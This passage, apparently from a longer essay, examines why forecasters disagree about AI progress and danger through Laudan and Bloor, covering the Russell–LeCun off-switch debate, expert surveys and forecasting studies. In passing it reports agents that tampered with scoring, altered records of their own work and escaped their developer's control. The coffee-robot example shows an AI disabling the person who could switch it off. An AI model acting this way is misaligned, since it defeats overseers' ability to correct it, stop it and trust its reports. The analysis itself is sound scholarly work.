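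Laudan would first examine the samples of text and the likely drawbacks of delay. If these led OpenAI to its decision, he would seek no further explanation. Bloor would also ask what the company gained, since a model too dangerous to release attracts attention. He would ask the same about the researchers who objected. Merton had listed communal ownership of results among the norms of science, and people trained to follow that norm might well object to secrecy more than company managers did. Either side could also have had sound arguments.

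### Whether AI would want to dominate

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, predicted in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article for Scientific American, that people would stay in control of AI. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an animal achieve its goals but does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and gave only some of them a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for instance, are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchies. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it needs neither instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Even in the worst case, they wrote, "the robots will remain under our command".

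The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied on Facebook that an AI system could seek power without any such instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot can press a button that disables the person.

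Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person will switch the robot off with probability *q*, and the robot otherwise always succeeds. Then:

- value of leaving the person alone = 1 − *q*
- value of pressing the button = 1

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever *q* is above zero. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which reduces the value of pressing it to 1 − *c*. The robot then leaves the person alone if *c* is larger than *q*.

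Both points are correct in the example, so the disagreement is about whether designers can foresee the actions they need to penalise. Russell pointed out that Facebook had maximised clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had noticed this and changed the objective. He added that a machine built specifically to stop a dangerous AI would beat it, given similar computing power. Zador thought that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because they would retaliate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio concluded that it was unclear whether people could solve the problem, but reasonable to think they might.

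The evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports Russell's view that an AI can behave dangerously without a drive to dominate. Nobody gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face such a drive, yet they tried to tamper with the scoring, and some tried to alter the records of their own work, apparently because this would help them pass. The o3 experiment also shows that a model can use its intelligence for goals its developers did not choose. The argument from evolution rules out one source of dangerous behaviour, but not the one Russell described.

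It is less clear that LeCun was wrong about safeguards. The o3 versions had no safety training, so he could say that their developers had not yet added the safeguards. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that such training would only teach a model what graders reward. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence against him, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and failed, though one failure does not show that better safeguards are impossible.

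The evidence also does not show that AI systems want to survive or rule. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own success would not do that. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to avoid modification, so their results cannot show that the model wants to preserve itself. The agents escaped OpenAI's control for several days, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that robots will always remain under our command, but they came nowhere near controlling people in general.

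The parts of the prediction therefore have to be judged separately. Zador and LeCun may be right that AI has no built-in drive to dominate, but they were wrong if they meant that AI would pursue only the goals people intended. Whether people will remain in control overall is still unresolved, because the article gave no date.

Laudan would ask how good their reasons were in 2019. LeCun could fairly say that almost no AI system then acted autonomously in the real world. But Russell had made the coffee argument publicly before the article appeared, and the article contained no answer to it. LeCun knew the argument and explained in the debate why he rejected it, so he had deliberated. Whether he deliberated well depends on how much weight a reasonable person would have given Russell's example.

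Bloor might begin with the article's remark that the fear of a takeover is puzzling "to a neuroscientist". Zador's discipline may have made evolution seem the natural comparison. LeCun worked for a company that depended on AI, and used its conduct as evidence that companies correct their mistakes. Russell had interests too, because he was promoting a different way of designing AI. None of this shows who was right, but it may help explain why the two sides drew opposite lessons from the same events at Facebook.

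### Correct predictions made for poor reasons

None of these four cases resembles Petra's, in which someone makes a correct prediction without good reasons. Good's expectation of neural circuitry comes closest, but even a speculative theory of the brain is some reason to expect a machine that resembles a brain. Cases like Petra's are probably hard to document, because people seldom publish their poor reasons and few historians look for them once a prediction has come true.

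Suppose that in 2016 a man named Walter predicted that AI systems would be cheating on tests within ten years. He knew nothing about AI, but an astrologer his family had consulted for decades had told him so. Walter was as right as Amodei and colleagues, and he also gave a deadline. Laudan's rule lets a sociologist ask how Walter's family came to trust astrologers.

### Forecasts that expected too little

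Good's date fits the common view that the field of AI is prone to repeated hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, had encountered this view. Someone who holds it may explain failed forecasts by enthusiasm or commercial interest. But recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

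| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

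Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027, so his Brier score is 0.86 if the solution holds up.

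Todd gives two explanations for his errors, and Laudan's rule treats them differently. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was a reasonable response to uncertain evidence, and the resulting mistake was like Oscar's. He also overlooked that, on the curve he was using, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. This was a slip in reasoning, so the rule permits a sociologist to investigate it, though the cause may have been haste rather than anything social.

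Bloor would ask what had led so many people to expect too little, just as he would ask what had led Good to expect too much. Todd's recollection of the response to his March 2025 article suggests one possible cause. Many readers accused him of accepting company leaders' hype, and forecasters who fear that accusation have a motive to choose lower numbers. The motive may not have affected their forecasts, however, since many of them may simply have relied on the slower progress of earlier years.

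Todd's examples are not independent, because faster progress in AI could make several of them too low at once. Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close to the actual result. For example, forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

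Cybench comes closer to measuring danger than a mathematics test does, but both attackers and defenders can use the skills it tests. Todd's scoring mainly measures the pace of progress and revenue growth, neither of which measures how much harm AI has done. AI's consequences need not keep pace with its abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026, but they were right that it would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

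## When informed forecasters still disagree about AI danger

Some people who have studied AI for years and know one another's arguments still give estimates of its danger that differ more than a hundredfold. Bloor argued that if both sides of a dispute are rational, their rationality cannot explain why they disagree. Researchers have tried in several studies to find out what does explain the disagreement about AI.

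### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the full study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024 and summarised it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

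For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median forecasts were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
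| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The study also had no comparison group that thought about AI for eight weeks without meeting the other side, so it can't show what the debate contributed.

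The institute found moderate evidence against the groups having misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points.

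Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when people reached new continents and large mammals died out. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

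Starting points like these can keep two forecasters in disagreement even if both reason correctly from the same evidence. Suppose a safety test produces a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, each forecaster should multiply the odds of a catastrophe by ten. Someone who began at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 10 to 4, or 71 per cent. Someone who began at 0.12 per cent moves to 1.2 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

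If both starting points are reasonable, Laudan's rule bars sociologists from explaining either forecast, as it would with Priestley and Lavoisier. The institute suggests studying whether professional training or personality affects how much people trust long theoretical arguments. Its own study can't answer this, because it recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Most of the sceptics were also professional generalists, while all the concerned participants were specialists, so any effect of training can't be separated from the effect of their social circles.

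One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. A colleague's alarm may be a good reason to worry, but people may also follow their colleagues to fit in, as Petra did with her friends, and the study does not separate these two explanations.

It did record what participants thought would change their minds, and their answers are testable claims about what causes their beliefs. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers could ask the same people again. If sceptics who regard the attack as such a demonstration have not changed their low estimates at all, their demand for demonstrations was probably not the main cause of those estimates.

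A historian can't easily use past accuracy to decide which side was rational. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows up on the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. It found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

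The people in that study knew both sides' arguments, but many AI experts may not. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about two-thirds of whom were academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) The survey asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
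|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to ensure that AI reliably pursues human values | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

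Experts who knew these ideas less well tended to worry less. Of those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The link could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was also weak (−0.23), so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51 per cent of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

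Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find causes. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention human extinction. Field found no clear sign that the warnings changed people's minds more than the article did. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of arguments that other people have studied for years.

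The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent far longer on the arguments than the people in Field's survey did, and hardly changed their views. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, although it may explain that of some of Field's respondents.

Even where it does, an academic who has never met an argument isn't irrational for that reason, and may reason well from the evidence available, as Oscar did at the bank. Laudan's rule would then leave a sociologist with nothing to explain, though there may be a social reason why the argument never reached the academic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. If they mostly wrote for one another, it is not surprising that other AI researchers don't know their vocabulary.

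Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on why experts may be sceptical. Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, argues that knowing one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Bloor would apply this kind of explanation to both sides. In the same survey, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could just as well attribute their concern to narrow training.

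The survey also reflects the views of academics more than those of safety researchers, who made up only 9 per cent of the sample. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

### Newer studies

Later research confirms that experts disagree, but explains less about why. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects an event in 2030 and another in 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years. Their own uncertainty gives an average variance of 5² = 25. Their central dates are each five years from the 2035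 midpoint, which adds another 25. If both experts expected the event in 2035, the total variance would fall from 50 to 25.

Murphy and colleagues also analysed 1.7 million words that participants wrote to explain their forecasts. Such explanations show which reasons people give, but not whether those reasons caused their beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, acknowledges that what speakers say may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions, and makes no claim about why they argue as they do. It finds that the speakers disagree less about morality than about how AI works and what will happen.

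*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, found that typical ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but that the experts differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. The experts answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what others said (the Delphi method). For the disagreements that remained, the paper proposes adversarial collaboration. The 2023 attempt at such collaboration suggests that it may clarify a disagreement without resolving it.

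### Patel and Erdil on the pace of AI

Two people who explained their views in November 2026 show the problem on a smaller scale. Earlier that year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. The argument has four steps:

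1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems whose answers can be checked. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
2. Much of AI research consists of similar problems. A new training method either improves a model's predictions on unseen text or it does not.
3. AI will therefore equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.
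4. Once it does, it will compress many years of progress into one.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil mainly doubts the fourth step, which requires AI to keep improving itself through better software, with a fixed supply of computer chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years.

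A small change in assumptions about the loop can greatly change the predicted date. Suppose that superhuman AI requires software to double in efficiency ten times, and that the first doubling takes six months. If AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, all ten take 27 months. If the remaining problems get harder and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer, all ten take 13 years. Forecasters cannot tell from the first doubling alone which will happen.

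Patel's stated reasons explain the change of mind fairly well. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's weak ability to learn was holding it back, and changed position during the three months when the mathematical results were accumulating. But the results don't explain why Patel and Erdil disagree, since both could have known about them. The results are strong evidence for the first step of the argument but much weaker evidence for the fourth.

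The two also use different comparisons. Patel compares AI research to mathematics. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. Someone who thinks of AI this way will expect better software to run into other obstacles. If the title gave Erdil's own view, Erdil has since moved to an earlier date too, though "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean the same thing.

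In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu, who doubts the second step. Wu argues that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure of progress, one that a system cannot game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. The mathematical results are again little help in deciding whether a few measures can stand in for intelligence in general.

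Laudan could treat Patel and Erdil as people choosing between two theories that the evidence supports about equally, and let a sociologist ask why each made their choice. If he thought one theory was clearly better, only the person who rejected it would need a sociological explanation. Bloor would ask where each of them learned to find their comparison natural. Their jobs seem unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Erdil works for a company that could gain from excitement about AI yet gives the later date, and Patel was a podcaster both before and after changing position.

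Patel and Erdil disagree about how fast AI will advance, which is a different question from how dangerous it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI by 2100 but very different chances of catastrophe. Someone could accept Patel's dates and still expect AI to treat people well. Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how AI would treat people as a separate question.

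### Social explanations of concern

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the people who worry about AI as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge, and ask how it sustains itself. They examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows the community's forums in the evenings.

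Ahmed and colleagues don't first show that the community's reasons fail, which Laudan would require before a social explanation of its beliefs. But they write largely about institutions, which he lets sociologists explain without that step, and they don't present their account as a refutation. They say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, which is reasonable if, for example, the same few people write the forecasts and judge the prizes.

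They also say they do not explore other communities in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who emphasise present harms. Bloor would want someone to study those researchers in the same way, but one study need not cover everyone. A harder problem is that describing a community does not show what made its members believe in the danger. Some were probably worried before they joined, and even the imaginary student reads arguments as well as meeting people.

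*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to argue for reform. It cites the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone will come to think alike. It proposes that researchers publish their work in a form outsiders can check. This would help outsiders evaluate the reasons for a belief, whatever its social causes.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres come closer to Laudan's order. They criticize the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they first argue that a system with no defined purpose "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", then ask why so many people treat building one as an unquestioned goal. They trace the goal to the eugenics movement of the twentieth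 century, through seven ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism and five others.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, is mainly about what motivates the drive to build AGI, rather than simply an attempt to explain away fear of it. If nobody can test such a system for safety, that is a reason to be concerned about it. The paper's first step therefore casts doubt on the plan to build AGI but not on the belief that AGI would be dangerous.

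They do criticise how the fear is used. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports their argument that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they have already done. This may be true, but it does not show that a company's interest caused anyone's belief.

Gebru and Torres trace both the promise of an AI utopia and the threat of an AI apocalypse to the same ideologies. Bloor should approve of explaining hope and fear in the same way, but he would also want an account of why Gebru and Torres reject these ideologies. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. A shared ideology might explain why both think AI matters so much, but not why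 only one of them fears it.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offers a simpler explanation of concern about AI danger. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a motive to believe they are right. The commenter follows Laudan's order, arguing that the case for concern is weak before explaining why people believe it. On this view, a long argument must be weak if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But experts have since done as well as superforecasters on near-term questions, so it's not obvious whose doubts should count for more. The commenter admits that superforecasters may have biases too, but thinks they have less to lose by changing their minds, though that might not be true of someone whose reputation rests on careful, modest forecasts.

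### Social explanations of scepticism

People alarmed by AI also have explanations of scepticism. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues would have said they would worry once AI agents escaped from containment and conspired to hack websites, or once AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains that sceptics deny ever having doubted that they would, and then set a new test.

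Aaronson too follows Laudan's order. He first argues that the sceptics' own tests have been met, then criticises their motives. Anyone who set these tests and has not changed their mind at all seems to be reasoning badly. But not all of today's sceptics set them. A sceptic might also have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent, a large change that still leaves them far below the concerned group. Aaronson attributes his own change of mind to the evidence, and says that only "a particular kind of idiot" could deny the recent advances. Bloor would ask what led Aaronson to treat those events as the right tests, and whether people who expect disaster also set new dates when old ones pass.

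Sceptics who work for AI companies may also have a commercial motive. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5). But they agreed less that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly wanted to avoid the cost of safety. The industry group was small, so neither difference is strong evidence.

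Commercial interest can also favour dramatic claims. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* attributes talk of imminent AGI partly to marketing, and notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company may therefore gain by persuading investors that its AI will soon be extremely powerful and regulators that it will be safe. Anyone who explains an employee's view by the company's interest has to say which of these interests shaped it.
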